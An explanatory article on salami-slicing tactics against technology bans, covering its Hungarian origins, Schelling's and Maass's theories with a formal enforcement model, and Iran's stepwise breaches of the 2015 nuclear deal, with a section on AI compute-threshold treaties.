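# Salami-slicing tactics against technology bans

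## What salami-slicing is, and what a ban needs to hold

Salami-slicing is the deliberate pursuit of a prohibited or resisted result through a series of steps, or slices, each too small to provoke a response. A technology ban is any treaty, law or company policy that forbids an activity outright or above some measured value. Whoever enforces a ban has to decide that a particular act is worth the trouble of stopping. If no single act ever is, the ban can lose its effect without anyone openly breaking it.

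Suppose a treaty forbids its members to build any rocket with a range above 300 kilometres. One member builds a rocket that flies 290 kilometres. The next year it tests a larger engine on a stand, which the treaty allows because it covers only complete rockets. It then develops a second stage for weather research, and a guidance unit for a satellite launcher that it says it will buy abroad. Inspectors visit every project and find no rocket above the limit. Five years after signing, the member's engineers need only a few weeks to assemble the four permitted products into a forbidden rocket, and the other members have to decide whether to start a crisis over that final step.

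Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, described his country's nuclear work in much the same terms in a television interview in February 2024. He compared it to making the parts of a car, and said Iran had made the gearbox and the engine but that each part served its own purpose. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, take the remark as a description of a state that has gathered what it needs for a bomb in case its leaders decide to build one.

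### From Budapest to Schelling

The name comes from Hungarian politics. In the November 1945 election the Communist Party won 17 per cent of the vote and the Smallholders' Party 56 per cent. By the middle of 1948 the Communists had absorbed the Social Democrats and held the leading role in the government. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, later told a party training course how they had forced the Smallholders to expel their own people group by group, which he called "Salami Tactics" (Rakosi 1952, *How we took over Hungary*). In March 1946, after a demonstration by more than 40,000 workers, the Smallholders expelled 21 of their deputies, and further expulsions followed until the party began to fall apart.

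The Communists also increased their demands on property gradually. They first asked for government control of the banks, and only later for nationalisation of the largest ones. In industry they began with the mines, and the process took four or five phases over several years. According to Rakosi, modest opening claims kept opponents from joining forces, because the owner of a machine factory had little reason to fight over the mines.

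The phrase predates the speech. Popik's *Salami Tactics*, an online entry on its history, reproduces the Oxford English Dictionary's citations. The earliest, from a magazine in June 1947, has the citizens of Budapest remarking that Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami. The Communists also took some power all at once. TIME, reporting on the speech in 1952, noted that they had insisted on complete control of the secret police from the start. With that force in Communist hands and Soviet troops in the country, the Smallholders faced much more than a series of small requests, so the Hungarian case is weak evidence for what slicing can achieve without a threat behind it.

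Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, applied the idea from party politics to deterrence. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he credits the invention to a child. A parent tells the child not to go in the water, so he sits on the bank with his feet in it. If the parent allows that, he stands up, since no more of him is wet than before. He wades at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, and argues that it averages out because he goes back and forth. Before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. At each stage the child compares his position with his previous one rather than with the original rule.

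Schelling traces the weakness to the commitment itself. Most commitments are vague in their details, sometimes on purpose but more often because nobody can define them exactly. Violations below some threshold do not trigger a response at all. No government, for example, starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered across a border. Because the threshold is unclear, an intruder can test it with a small violation. He calls it an accident if he meets resistance, and otherwise uses it as a precedent for going further. When there is no sharp break between minor and major violations, he can increase them so gradually that there is never an obvious time to respond.

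Schelling did not think salami tactics always worked. The Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time, then misjudged how much the United States would tolerate. He suggests that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response. Vagueness can also work against the intruder if the defender has a reputation for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to. Schelling compares this to an occasional booby trap, placed at random by someone who cannot afford a reliable tripwire.

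### What salami-slicing is not

Salami-slicing does not require secrecy, though people confuse it with a large secret breach. A state that builds a hidden weapons plant breaks a ban in one act and relies on nobody finding out. The everyday definition of salami-slicing, which The Christian Science Monitor's *The (salty) secret life of salami* takes from Wikipedia, does mention clandestine means, but the tactic can also be carried out openly. Levite and Dalton point out that a state nearing the bomb may accept international inspection and use its dealings with the inspectors to support a claim that it got there legitimately. Better inspection would expose a hidden plant, but it does much less against a step that everyone already sees and nobody thinks worth a fight.

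Honest compliance differs from salami-slicing in its result. A paint maker that responds to a ban by replacing the forbidden solvent with a harmless one avoids the harm that the drafters wanted to prevent. On paper this can look just like slicing, since both keep to the letter of the rule. Numerical rules make the difference hard to judge. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a legal paper on AI regulation, quotes the complaint that a limit on computing rewards developers for getting under it whether or not their systems become less dangerous. A developer who responds to that reward may have no forbidden goal in mind, and an outsider who sees only the finished design often can't tell whether they do.

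Slicing is hardest to distinguish from drift, in which a ban erodes just as gradually but nobody plans it. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023), a political science article, traces drift to rules that stay fixed while the world around them changes. The fixed part may be a number, such as the $200 tax Congress put on machine guns, short-barrelled shotguns and some other weapons in 1934. That was worth more than $4,000 in today's money, enough to keep most people from owning one. Congress left the sum unchanged for the next 89 years, and inflation reduced it to about 5 per cent of its original value. Other controls on these guns remain, but the tax no longer deters most buyers, and gun owners didn't have to do anything to weaken it. The fixed part may also be a category. The article's example is the rule that let American states collect sales tax only from companies with a physical presence in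 the state, which online shopping made obsolete.

In nuclear policy, Levite and Dalton use "latency" for weapons-relevant capability that builds up unintentionally from peaceful or other military work, and "hedging" for deliberately gathering the same means while holding back from building a bomb. They picture a mountain path where casual hikers and climbers bound for the summit share the lower slopes, and an observer at the bottom may be unable to tell them apart.

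The answer matters because a threat can deter a slicer, but drift has nobody behind it to deter, so the rule's keepers need to revise it on schedule. In practice the two overlap, because someone who notices that inflation or technical progress is making a rule ineffective can block its revision. *Litigating Policy Drift* observes that such policy makers can plausibly deny any intent.

### Four ways to write a ban

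How much room a slicer has depends partly on how the drafters wrote the ban. They can list forbidden items, set a threshold, forbid a purpose, or forbid an outcome. Many real rules combine these.

A ban that lists specific chemicals, machines or lines of research is vulnerable to salami-slicing because a developer can replace the listed items one at a time with unlisted ones that serve the same purpose.

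A threshold is a measured value at which a rule begins to apply, such as a weight, a range or an amount of computing. Its weakness is that several activities just below it can together achieve what one activity above it would.

A purpose test bans activities based on what they are for, regardless of the item or method used. It therefore covers unlisted items as well as listed ones, but nearly every part of a dangerous project has some innocent use, and the purpose may become clear only when the parts are combined. Salehi's car analogy is an argument of this kind.

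A ban that forbids only an outcome is the narrowest kind, since it permits everything short of the last step. That step can be very short. Levite and Dalton recall that American intelligence thought Israel could, as early as 1968, assemble nuclear weapons by connecting the "last wires". India and Pakistan in the 1990s needed only hours or days to put a bomb together. None of the three had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced these weapons, so they were not salami-slicing a ban they had accepted. But a treaty member could in principle get similarly close, and Levite and Dalton describe a strategy of getting within three to six months of a bomb without unequivocally breaking the treaty.

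Proposals to ban dangerous AI development mostly use thresholds, and they rely on a few technical terms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Inference is running a trained model. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.

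*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times that. Monitoring would start at 10²² FLOP, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips can perform in about a week. The drafters chose to count operations because they are fairly easy to define and measure. Banning AIs above some level of ability would address their concern more directly, but they note that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before someone trains it.

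A compute threshold is therefore a proxy for danger, and a system below it can still be dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how progress in algorithms steadily lowers the compute needed for a given level of capability. This is drift when it results from general research, and slicing when a developer chooses methods in order to reach a forbidden capability while staying under the threshold. The measured compute may be identical in both cases. Planners have tried to account for this by adding other kinds of rules. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime, based on the draft treaty, that restricts research that would make the threshold less effective but allows inference on existing systems, because these are not catastrophically dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes among its options a ban on specific lines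 of algorithmic research, though this would not cover any line of research it fails to list.

### What any ban needs

Any ban needs a definition that its members share. Diplomats have managed for decades without a complete definition of a nuclear weapons programme. Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) found no clear, internationally accepted account of which activities or technologies make up such a programme, and they argue that this gap makes disputes harder to settle peacefully. The gap also helps a slicer, who can dispute what each step means.

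A ban also needs detection, and someone willing to respond to what is found. Arms control has always been better at detection than at response. According to Defense One's *The Most Dangerous Word in the Draft Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), no treaty to reduce nuclear dangers contains the word "enforcement". Treaties relied on monitoring instead, on the theory that early warning would give the other parties time to act. If talks failed, those parties could complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. Early warning helps only if the parties are willing to act on it, and a slicer targets that willingness.

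Willingness to enforce a ban has to be tied to specific acts, so governments announce red lines, which are stated limits whose crossing should bring a response. Leaders tend to put off drawing them. Every American president since George W. Bush has kept "all options" open against an Iranian bomb. Yet Brewer and Miller (2021) observe in *A Redline for Iran?* that for most of that time Washington did not have to think very concretely about which Iranian advance would trigger an attack, because Iran was still many months or years from having the material for a bomb. By the time the question became urgent, Iran had already taken many of the steps that a red line might have covered.

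Finally, a ban needs enough members. A state that gives up a useful technology while its rivals keep it puts itself at a disadvantage and gains little safety, so its willingness to stay in depends on how many others do. The critical mass is the number of members above which staying in is the better choice for each of them and the ban sustains itself. Below that number, every departure makes the next one more likely. Members would also have to respond to violations, and Rákosi's remark about modest claims applies here. A step that alarms two governments but not twenty others may never produce a coalition large enough to punish it.

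Restraint is still possible. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which ended in abandonment. The essay lists features that seem to have helped past restraint, including a long development path with an uncertain reward and no profitable use along the way, and finds such features absent or weaker in AI. This matters for slicing because a developer who can profit from every stage has a genuine commercial reason for each slice, while one who can sell nothing until the whole technology works has to justify the cost of each early step by the end result.

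### A theory about territory

The theory of salami-slicing comes mostly from studies of territorial conflict, so applying it to technology bans needs testing against the record of arms and technology controls. Schelling wrote about Berlin, Cuba and the island of Quemoy off the Chinese coast. *Salami Tactics*, by the political scientist Richard Maass, is the fullest recent treatment. It draws its cases from the American annexation of Florida and Russia's moves into Georgia and Ukraine, and includes a formal model of when the tactic is worthwhile. It defines salami tactics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis against a rival without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a completed change that the other side must either accept or make sacrifices to reverse.

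Parts of this apply easily to technology bans. Once an enrichment plant is finished, whoever wants it gone has to start the fight, as with an occupied hill. Schelling's child is closer to a technology ban than to a border dispute, since he is testing a rule. Other parts fit less well. *Salami Tactics* assumes an enduring rivalry in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a company and its regulator may not have that kind of relationship. Engineers also cannot unlearn a method the way an army can withdraw from a district. And a soldier who crosses a border even briefly has trespassed, whereas many slices of a technology project break no rule, so the other side may have nothing to protest until the last one.

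## Why no single step is worth punishing

A government that discovers a slice can let it stand or act to undo it. Undoing it may mean sanctions, a trade dispute, an air strike or a war, while the slice may be one new machine in one building. Richard Maass's formal model in *Salami Tactics* compares what the government would lose under each option. Anyone who enforces a technology ban has to make much the same comparison.

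### The defender's comparison

In the model, the slicer first decides whether to make a change, and the defender then decides whether to accept it or retaliate. Retaliation can be any punishment, including economic sanctions, whereas many earlier models let the defender choose only between giving in and going to war.

If the defender accepts, it loses i, the value of this step, and expects to lose a further x to later steps. If it retaliates, it pays r. With probability v the retaliation works and the defender loses neither i nor x. Otherwise it loses both and has paid r for nothing. Accepting therefore costs i + x, while retaliating costs r + (1 − v)(i + x) on average. The defender does better to accept when

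r > v(i + x)

or, in words, when a response costs more than the losses it can be expected to save.

The slicer makes a similar calculation. Let p be the probability that the defender accepts, c the cost of carrying out the step, u the punishment if the defender retaliates, and y the further gains that the slicer expects. The slicer should go ahead when

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + y) > c + (1 − p)u

The left side is what the slicer can expect to keep, and the right side is what it can expect to lose. If the defender is certain to accept, p equals 1 and the condition becomes i + y > c.

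The two sides may have different ideas of what comes next, so x and y are separate numbers. Combining the conditions for a slicer to get away with it gives r > v(c + x − y). This inequality is necessary but not sufficient, since the two original conditions must also hold. It shows that the slicer is best placed when it plans on large further gains and the defender expects few.

### Five conditions, and the case of Florida

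In the model, salami tactics are most attractive when retaliation would burden the defender heavily, retaliation is unlikely to reverse the step, the step itself takes little to carry out, the defender has little fear of further steps, and the slicer expects further gains. *Salami Tactics* finds all five conditions in the American annexation of Florida between 1810 and 1819.

Spain, which owned Florida, could not risk a war because its colonies in Latin America were already in revolt. President James Madison committed few resources, sending one agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida. A month after local rebels captured the fort at Baton Rouge, he annexed the surrounding district. By 1818 General Andrew Jackson had seized every remaining Spanish fort but one, which left Spain little chance of restoring its authority.

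American leaders meanwhile played down their ambitions. They blamed the incursions on renegades and offered to respect a firm border with Spanish Mexico. The United States gave up its claim to Texas in the treaty of 1819, but six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated that treaty, told his envoy in Mexico to ask about moving the border into Texas.

Maass chose Florida because it fit the model closely, so the case illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. A test would also need cases where the five conditions held but nobody tried salami tactics, and Maass leaves those to later research.

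The model also covers a slicer who expects punishment but goes ahead because the prize is valuable enough and the defender has little chance of taking it back. Maass explains Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea this way. Russia's prime minister put the cost of the resulting sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, though Vladimir Putin had probably expected less. The sanctions did not return Crimea to Ukraine.

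The model needs one adjustment for technology. It uses a single probability, v, both for undoing the latest step and for preventing later ones. These probabilities can differ when the step consists of learning a method, because a sanction that cannot undo the step may still stop engineers from building the next machine. If v is only the chance of undoing the step and w is the chance of preventing later ones, the defender should accept the step when r > vi + wx. Responding to an irreversible step can still be worthwhile, but only for the later steps it might prevent, so the defender needs a reason to believe that more are coming.

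### Ten slices

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a breach consists of ten slices, each of which causes the defender a loss of 1. Responding causes a loss of 4.2 and has a 0.8 chance of success. Success stops the current slice and all later ones but does not recover earlier losses.

If the slicer takes all ten at once, a response saves 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. That is more than 4.2, so the defender responds. If the slicer takes only the first slice and the defender expects nothing to follow, a response saves 0.8. The defender accepts the first slice as long as it expects less than 4.25 in further losses, because 0.8 × (1 + 4.25) = 4.2.

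A defender who foresees all ten slices responds to the first because 8 is at stake. If it had let the first four pass, it would still respond to the fifth, because doing so would save 4.8. At the sixth, only five slices remain, and a response would save 4.0, which is less than it costs. The defender therefore accepts that slice and every later one, even though it knows what the slicer is doing.

Most defenders are somewhere in between. They suspect a campaign but can't rule out a single harmless step. The last column of the table gives the minimum probability the defender must assign to a full campaign for a response to be worthwhile, if the only alternative is that the slicer stops after the current slice.

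| Slice | Slices left, including this one | Average saving if all will follow | Confidence needed to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.0 | 47% |
| 2 | 9 | 7.2 | 53% |
| 3 | 8 | 6.4 | 61% |
| 4 | 7 | 5.6 | 71% |
| 5 | 6 | 4.8 | 85% |
| 6 | 5 | 4.0 | no level is enough |

As the defender waits for more evidence, each slice makes the pattern easier to recognise but leaves less to save, so the defender needs to be surer than before to justify punishment. A slicer who can keep the defender in doubt through the first five slices is safe from punishment afterwards. Innocent explanations are therefore very useful to a slicer early on, even if nobody will believe them later.

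This can work with large slices too. With the same numbers, the slicer could take the whole prize in two halves. Responding to either half would save only 4.0, so a defender who judged each separately would accept both.

The example assumes that every slice does equal harm, which isn't true of many technologies. Suppose the first nine slices do only 0.1 of harm each and the tenth, which completes a weapon, does 9.1. Responding to the last slice would prevent about 7.3 of expected harm, so the defender could safely wait for it. But the earlier slices may have made the project harder to stop, for example by spreading it over many sites. If they have cut a response's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4, responding prevents only about 3.6, and the defender gives in at the final step as well. Waiting is reasonable only if the defender can still act effectively at the end.

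### When several states have to enforce

Bans usually have several enforcers. Suppose four states share the losses in the example equally. Stopping the whole breach saves the group 8 but each state only 2. A state that responded alone would lose 4.2 to save 2, so none will, even if the slicer takes all ten slices at once and openly.

The states could share the cost. Four would pay 1.05 each to gain 2, and three would pay 1.40 each and still benefit, but two would pay 2.10 each, more than they gain. A response therefore needs at least three contributors, and each state would prefer to let three others pay while it gains 2 for nothing, which economists call free-riding.

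Delay makes the problem worse. At the fifth slice, a response is worth 1.20 to each state, so three states paying 1.40 each would lose money, and all four have to take part. If nobody expects a slice to lead to more, even splitting the cost equally among all four states fails, because each would pay 1.05 to save 0.20.

Real enforcers also differ in what they want. Spain sought support against the United States from the other European powers but found them unsympathetic. Britain, whose navy gave it the decisive say on American questions, preferred to press Spain for trade concessions. At a conference in October 1818, Britain's foreign secretary secured an agreement to refuse Spain military aid. *Salami Tactics* presents this as one reason why Spain had so much to lose by retaliating.

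### Fearon on small and large steps

In the ten-slice example, slicing gets past the first five slices only if the defender underestimates what is coming. Fearon (1996) shows in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* that slicing can work even against a defender who foresees everything.

He imagines two states that divide a territory between them. In each period, state A announces a new division, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. A war eliminates one of them. A's chance of winning depends on how much of the territory it held in the previous period, so every concession B makes also lowers B's chance of winning a later war. Both states know all this, and they know that A cannot bind itself to stop asking for more.

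Fearon proves that the only outcome in which both states act rationally at every point contains no war. The proof assumes that neither state is risk-seeking, that the territory can be divided as finely as the states like, and that the odds of winning change smoothly as territory changes hands. When A has the upper hand, it takes just enough in each period to leave B indifferent between accepting and fighting. War is destructive, so B would always rather give up a small enough slice and keep the rest in peace for another period.

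In the simplest version, A's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Each slice then has the size

k(1 − δ)²

where k is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight B gives to the next period compared with the present one. To take some illustrative values, let k be 2, where holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1, and let δ be 0.9. Each slice is then 2 per cent of the territory, and a state that starts with half of it disappears after 25 periods. If δ is 0.95, the slices shrink to half a per cent and the process takes 100 periods. A more patient defender gives up less each time, but it still gives way.

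Fearon compares this with a dispute over something that has no effect on military strength. In that case, A would take a larger share, k(1 − δ), all at once and ask for nothing more. With k at 2 and δ at 0.9, that share is 20 per cent, as much as A would gain from ten periods of slicing. So the defender's fear of the future does make it resist harder, but this prevents only large demands.

How far slicing goes depends on how much extra territory improves the odds of winning. If a little more territory improves them greatly, the side that starts out weaker eventually loses all or nearly all of what it has. If it matters less, the concessions shrink and the two sides settle at a roughly equal division. This happens because the state losing ground becomes more determined as it has less left, and its strength falls too slowly to cancel this out.

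The result changes when A cannot take small steps. Suppose the territory consists of a few islands that nobody can divide. If B cares enough about the future, it would rather fight than give up even one. There is then a war if A prefers war to the present division, and otherwise the division stays as it is.

A sudden jump in military advantage has a similar effect. Fearon mentions rivers, mountain ranges and strategic ground such as the Golan Heights, where a small transfer of land could change the likely result of a war. Both states would be better off if B could trust A's promise not to exploit the advantage, but B has no reason to, and may fight to keep A from gaining it. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive wars and some first strikes.

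Fearon's proof therefore doesn't show that small steps always succeed or that large ones always lead to war. A large step leads to war only if the defender is patient enough and the other side would rather fight than accept things as they are. The peaceful result also need not hold when the two states value the future differently, a correction that *Salami Tactics* attributes to the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux.

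Weapons that work only when complete create this kind of jump. The theory suggests that resistance should be strongest just before the jump, when the next small step would change the balance. But the defenders have to know where that point is. They can find a mountain range on a map, but for a new technology they may have to rely on estimates that the slicer disputes.

### Red lines and grey areas

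Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, studies how challengers get around the red lines that governments announce. In Altman's account of a crisis, the challenger looks for gains it can take without crossing a red line or openly attacking, and the defender tries to draw lines that leave no such gains available. This differs from the usual view, in which each side tries to convince the other that it is willing to fight.

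On this account, a red line is weak when it contains a grey area, meaning an act it does not clearly cover. Altman tested the idea with case studies of the Berlin Blockade and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and with data on every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds of these seizures targeted a geographical grey area. Some were islands between the main territories of two states, and others were places where the border was ambiguous.

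The figure covers only places that somebody seized. Measuring how much a grey area raises the risk would also require counting the disputed islands and unclear borders that nobody seized. The data do support the view that slicing is a common way to gain territory. By Altman's count, reported in *Salami Tactics*, states since the First World War have been about nine times more likely to gain land by fait accompli than by threatening the owner into handing it over.

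Technology bans have grey areas too, like the engine tests that the imagined rocket treaty did not cover. A more exact rule is the natural remedy, though NSI (2018), in slides based on Altman's research, warns that a clearly declared policy is not a complete solution. It recommends tripwires, such as troops stationed where an intruder would have to attack them, but adds that deploying them can itself be provocative.

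A defender can also choose separately how clear to be about its demand and about the penalty. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders often stated exactly what they would not accept but left open how they would respond. This approach removes the grey area without committing the defender to a war over a minor violation.

Altman's approach assumes that both sides are reluctant to be the first to use force. A South Asian Voices review of a later article of his argues that this assumption fails for India and Pakistan, since both states use force when they see an opportunity. If that is right, a challenger there has less need to look for gaps. The objection may matter less for technology bans, where the challenger is usually trying to build something and gains little from an open fight.

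### What experiments add

Everything so far assumes that the defender notices each step and thinks about what may follow. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, tested whether people do this by asking participants to approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in a jar. For some participants the estimates rose above the true amount a little at a time, and for others they jumped. Participants were more likely to approve inflated estimates that had risen gradually, which fits Schelling's story of the child wading into the water.

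The finding needs support from other researchers. Harvard University revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct, which she denies, in four papers other than the 2009 study.

In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, Köbis and colleagues (2017) ran four experiments and found that participants were more likely to commit a seriously corrupt act when they could do so straight away than when they had worked up to it through minor ones. This counts against the idea that gradual change always makes misconduct easier, but it does not contradict the jar experiment, because it concerns wrongdoers rather than observers. Neither study involved anything like a government with inspectors and written records of where the original line was.

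Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, studied how parties act together by putting players into groups of ten and letting them pay into a common fund. If a group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large part of their money. When the players knew the threshold was 150 units, most groups raised enough. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, contributions collapsed and the groups almost always suffered the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss had much less effect.

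When players know the threshold, they can see when one more contribution will decide the outcome, so each has a strong reason to contribute. If the threshold is uncertain, another contribution lowers the risk only slightly, and free-riding becomes tempting again. In a 2014 follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of uncertainty and found that cooperation recovered only once the range was quite small.

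These players were paying to avoid a shared danger and did not have to punish anyone, so the comparison with a ban is loose. It still suggests that enforcers may struggle to cooperate when they agree that a technology becomes dangerous at some point but disagree about where. Better forecasts may not help much until they are quite precise.

### When slicing fails

A visible pattern is the slicer's main problem. Each additional step gives the defender a reason to expect more, which raises x in the model. After Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, the United States did little beyond flying a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sending humanitarian aid. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States imposed a series of sanctions together with the European Union. *Salami Tactics* attributes part of the change to the pattern formed by the two interventions, though the annexation was also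 more flagrant. A slicer can reduce this risk by going more slowly or taking steps that look unrelated, but it then has to wait longer for the result.

Slicing also fails if the defender loses little by responding. In the ten-slice example, a single defender would punish even one isolated slice if doing so meant a loss of less than 0.8. With four enforcers, one of them would act alone only if its loss were below 0.2. Maass advises governments to prepare a range of non-military punishments, since a threat of war over a minor interest is hard to believe.

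Some governments make the response automatic. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), give the example of trade law, where many countries have procedures that impose tariffs when another country subsidises its exports. With an automatic penalty, officials don't have to decide each time whether a small violation is worth a quarrel. But a trigger sensitive enough to catch every violation will also react to innocent events. Two governments can settle a mistaken tariff later, but in Slantchev's other example, a missile-warning system registers a falling satellite as an attack, and an automatic response could start a war. Automatic enforcement therefore suits small violations and small penalties better than large ones.

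A defender can also make small steps impossible. Slantchev describes how the Soviet Union might have taken West Berlin gradually, first sending advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the local forces, then a division to calm the border incidents that followed. No single move would have counted as an invasion. American troops in Europe were too few to win a land war, but the Soviet army could not have advanced without attacking them in strength, which would have made its intentions unmistakable. An inspector's seal on a piece of equipment works similarly, because the operator cannot break it a little at a time.

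Maass (2025), applying related reasoning to international law, argues that legal responses to aggression short of war should aim at denial, which means making the aggressor's gains hard to obtain. Denial has an advantage over punishment because once the defender has blocked the next step, the slicer faces the difficult decision of whether to start a confrontation. A defender who relies on punishment has to start one after the loss.

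Finally, the model assumes a zero-sum rivalry, which may not describe a company and its regulator. A new product that earns the company large profits may also bring the regulator's country jobs and tax revenue, which lowers the loss i and makes the regulator slower to respond. But a company that considers a step routine may not realise how seriously the regulator takes it, and may provoke a response it didn't expect. Maass acknowledges that salami tactics are less likely to go according to plan when the two sides value the stakes differently.

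## Iran's enrichment of uranium since 2019

Between 2019 and 2025 Iran exceeded the limits of a nuclear agreement one after another, usually announcing each step in advance. Inspectors measured its uranium every few months, so there is a record of how far each step went. Other governments responded with protests, sanctions and talks for six years but failed to stop the programme, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

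### Why enrichment suits small steps

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Most power reactors run on fuel with 4 to 5 per cent U-235, while nuclear weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Iran raises the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Each machine separates very little, so engineers connect about 170 of them in a cascade. As Samore (2022) explains in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb*, the same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, and the main difference is how they are connected.

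The early stages of enrichment take most of the effort. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are U-235. A plant has to remove 965 of the other atoms to reach 20 per cent U-235, and only about 27 more to reach 90 per cent.

Engineers measure the effort as separative work. They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of U-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work equals the total value of the product and the waste minus the value of the starting material. The table applies this formula to producing uranium enriched to 90 per cent U-235, assuming that the waste contains 0.3 per cent U-235. The last column gives Samore's rough figures for the gas needed to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, the amount usually assumed for one bomb.

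| Enrichment reached | Share of the work already done | Gas needed for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 64% | 1,000 kg |
| 20% | 90% | 200 kg |
| 60% | 98% | 60 kg |

A state can therefore do nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade while citing a civilian use. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in 2009 and said it was for a research reactor in Tehran, which does run on such fuel.

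### The 2015 deal

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The other parties lifted sanctions in return. The negotiators aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the weapon would take longer, and estimates of how much longer vary widely.

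Breakout time depends mainly on the power of the centrifuges and on how enriched the starting material is. Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was one to two months. To raise this to about a year, the deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms, both for fifteen years. Iran also had to give up nearly 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, cut its basic centrifuges from about 18,000 to 5,000, and stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.

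The one-year margin came from all these limits together. If Iran went slightly over one of them, breakout time shortened only a little, and no other government had much reason to start a crisis over it.

### Five steps, then 60 per cent

President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year. In May 2019 it announced that it would exceed them one at a time, roughly every two months, until the remaining parties delivered the promised economic benefits.

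Iran's enriched-uranium stockpile passed the nuclear deal's 300-kilogram limit on 1 July 2019, and a week later Iran enriched to 4.5 per cent. In *The Impact* (2019), the Arms Control Association judged that the larger stockpile put the deal at risk but posed no significant proliferation threat. In *Iran's nuclear escalation raises stakes for U.S. and Europe* (2019), Axios wrote that one option for the Europeans was to condemn the latest move but treat it as diplomatic brinkmanship.

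In September Iran started using more advanced centrifuges. In November it took the fourth step, resuming enrichment at Fordow. *Iran's Nuclear Violations*, an analysis by the Israeli institute INSS, described this as the most serious step so far. In the fifth step, in January 2020, Iran declared that its enrichment programme no longer faced any restrictions. The Arms Control Association still did not think Iran was rushing to build a bomb, and thought the breaches could be quickly reversed. Meanwhile, the United States expanded its sanctions and the European parties tried to preserve the deal.

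Iran took larger steps in 2021, after a new Iranian law called for major nuclear advances. In January it resumed 20 per cent enrichment at Fordow. In February it made 3.6 grams of uranium metal, which the deal had forbidden until 2031, according to The Iran Primer.

That month Iran also cut back monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its inspectors have since had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges. Iran also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the known plants, but they could no longer be sure how many centrifuges Iran had.

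In April 2021, after sabotage at its Natanz plant widely blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Britain, France and Germany threatened to restore UN sanctions. Samore writes that they held back for fear of upsetting the talks that had just begun in Vienna on reviving the deal.

### From 43 kilograms to 440.9

Iran never declared enrichment above 60 per cent, but it kept adding to its stock. In May 2022 it had 43 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, about two-thirds of what one bomb requires, and was making about 5 kilograms a month. Samore estimated its breakout time at a few weeks. In 2023 the IAEA questioned Iran about uranium particles at Fordow enriched to 83.7 per cent, close to weapons grade. Iran International reported that the G7 foreign ministers called on Iran to meet its obligations "without further delay".

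The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025. The stock had grown by an average of nearly 11 kilograms a month since May 2022, twice the earlier rate. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, it was enough for ten nuclear weapons by the agency's yardstick, if enriched further.

The day before, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors had found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement for failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The finding was not based on Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because the NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment.

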